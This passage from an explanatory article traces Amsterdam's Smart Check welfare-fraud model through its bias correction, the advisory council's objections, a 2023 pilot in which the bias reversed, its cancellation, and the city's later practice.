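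This worked on the old applications, and internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially, as did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which already disadvantaged the parents. The city had not checked whether applicants had children, and Lighthouse Reports found this gap only later.

### Advice the city took and advice it did not

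The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. The Participation Council, an advisory committee of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others, did not. The city first presented the plan to the council in the autumn of 2021, and the council remained unpersuaded after two more meetings.

In March 2022, two months before the city tried the model on recent applications, the Council advised the city to stop. According to the account on the city's research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam, the Council considered it discriminatory to treat year of birth as a risk factor. It also objected that the city was using residents' data without enough transparency or democratic control, and that processing so much personal information to catch a few irregularities was disproportionate. It put the share of fraudulent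 applications at about 3%.

The city removed age and some other inputs and carried on. Openresearch.amsterdam describes the Council's role as crucial, and the Council did improve the design. But it had objected to building the model at all, and the city treated that objection as advice on how to build it. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the Council would ever have agreed, because he thought its members were too afraid of another scandal like the one over childcare benefits.

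Elected councillors had even less influence. The city told them about Smart Check only in March 2023, the month it had planned to start the pilot.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected to the correction itself. He wrote that reweighting by nationality might help migrants on average but still leave migrant women worse off, and that fixing that might leave a problem for migrant women in particular postcodes. Such biases would also be hard to detect. The city had no good reply because its bias tests covered only one trait at a time.

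### The live pilot

The pilot ran for a few months between April and August 2023 (accounts differ on the exact dates) and covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were about as likely to be right as theirs. The bias against non-Dutch applicants and men was gone, but Dutch nationals and women were now more likely to be wrongly flagged.

The city's own evaluation was more favourable. According to Openresearch.amsterdam's summary, the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The journalists' account of performance deserves more trust, because they published their method and the totals behind it. The two accounts differ less on bias than they seem to. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men.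 A 22% higher rate for women would mean about 98 of the 800, and the usual significance test gives a *z* of 1.4, which chance could easily explain. If the model had wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women, *z* would be 2.1, just over the usual threshold. The pilot was too small to show firmly that the bias had reversed, but it gave the city no grounds for promising that the model was fair.

There is a further complication. Staff decided which flags were wrong, so a gap between groups could partly reflect how staff judged the applicants.

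De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot in late November 2023, the same month de Zwart formally recommended stopping. The city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, but the first figure is uncertain because existing staff did most of the work.

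### Four explanations

The team's view was roughly that the model was sound and needed more data and time. This accounts well for the excess of flags. Suppose half of the training cases merited investigation but only 7% of live applications did, and the two sets were otherwise alike. The odds for an applicant who scored exactly 0.56 would then be

(0.56 / 0.44) × (0.07 / 0.93) = 0.096,

which is a chance of about 9%. The cut-off was far too low for ordinary applicants, and Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have raised it. The change in who got wrongful flags is harder to explain this way. More records of the same kind would also have come from people whom caseworkers already suspected, with labels that depended on the same subjective judgement. The city had some warning that data would matter. CBS's *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, from the Dutch statistics office,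 describes a study completed at the city in 2020, which found that fairness formulas do not always deliver what they promise and that much depends on the quality of the original data.

A different measure of fairness would not have saved the project, because the pilot's results were poor on the measure the city had chosen and the model also failed to find more errors. The city may still have chosen the wrong measure, which would explain why the corrected model looked fair to the city while other gaps were growing. Lighthouse Reports goes too far in claiming that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. The mathematics shows only that an imperfect model cannot satisfy every definition of fairness at once when base rates differ.

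De Zwart and the Participation Council thought the project should never have begun. De Zwart doubts that a government has any right to judge people by predictions from past behaviour, and would rather have an algorithm that finds people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Council, wanted the city to deal with rising living costs, paperwork and official distrust. Amsterdam does have software that helps recipients. Algorithm Register's *Support income settlement assistance OIB* describes a tool that retrieves their income data so that they no longer have to fill in a paper declaration. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts argues that one can really establish discrimination only after it has happened, so it might be better to prevent fraud in the first place.

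The Council argued for stopping a year before the pilot, and the pilot confirmed its fear of discrimination strongly enough that the project ended. The weakness in the Council's argument is that caseworkers also profile applicants. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that stopping was also a decision to return to a process with its own biases. Van der Vliet replies that her group had always called that process discriminatory. Refusing the model was therefore reasonable, but it left applicants with the problem the model was supposed to solve.

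Amsterdam deserves credit for testing its model, finding a problem and stopping after about 1,600 applications. Rotterdam told the journalists that it had never tested whether its own welfare model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias. But Amsterdam's model had passed the impact assessments, the expert reviews and a bias test on old applications before the live trial caught the problem. The trial did some harm to the people it wrongly flagged, and Amsterdam stopped only because an alderman was willing to act on an inconclusive result.

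### Since the pilot

Caseworkers again choose whom to investigate. Bodaar says the city will not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. The city promised a report on human bias in the process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

Amsterdam conceded in a 2024 letter to councillors, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, that it cannot prevent bias entirely, because everyone has some. A second employee checks every decision on an application. The city also planned a pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. This is a good idea, because a random sample shows how common errors are in each group. If 5% of both Dutch and non-Dutch claims contain errors but caseworkers investigate non-Dutch claims at twice the rate, their suspicions are probably biased. The random checks would also supply the representative records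 that Smart Check lacked. No results appear to be public yet.

Complaints are a poor substitute. Between 2021 and 2023 the city received 301 complaints about how its staff treated people, but it does not sort them further, and since 2020 it has recorded only four whose subject line mentions discrimination. National evidence is thin too. In April 2024 a Dutch minister promised parliament a study of risk selection and random sampling. Two days later, officials explained that no such objective study existed (Ministerie van BZK, *Beslisnota Kamerbrief*, 2024).

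A revised welfare law will give caseworkers more freedom to take individual circumstances into account, according to the Nederlandse Arbeidsinspectie, the Dutch labour inspectorate, which interviewed staff in nine municipalities in 2025. That may help applicants whose situation fits no rule, but it also leaves more room for bias.

The city's Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use. It still states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and assesses applications better than staff do, and it does not mention the pilot's results.
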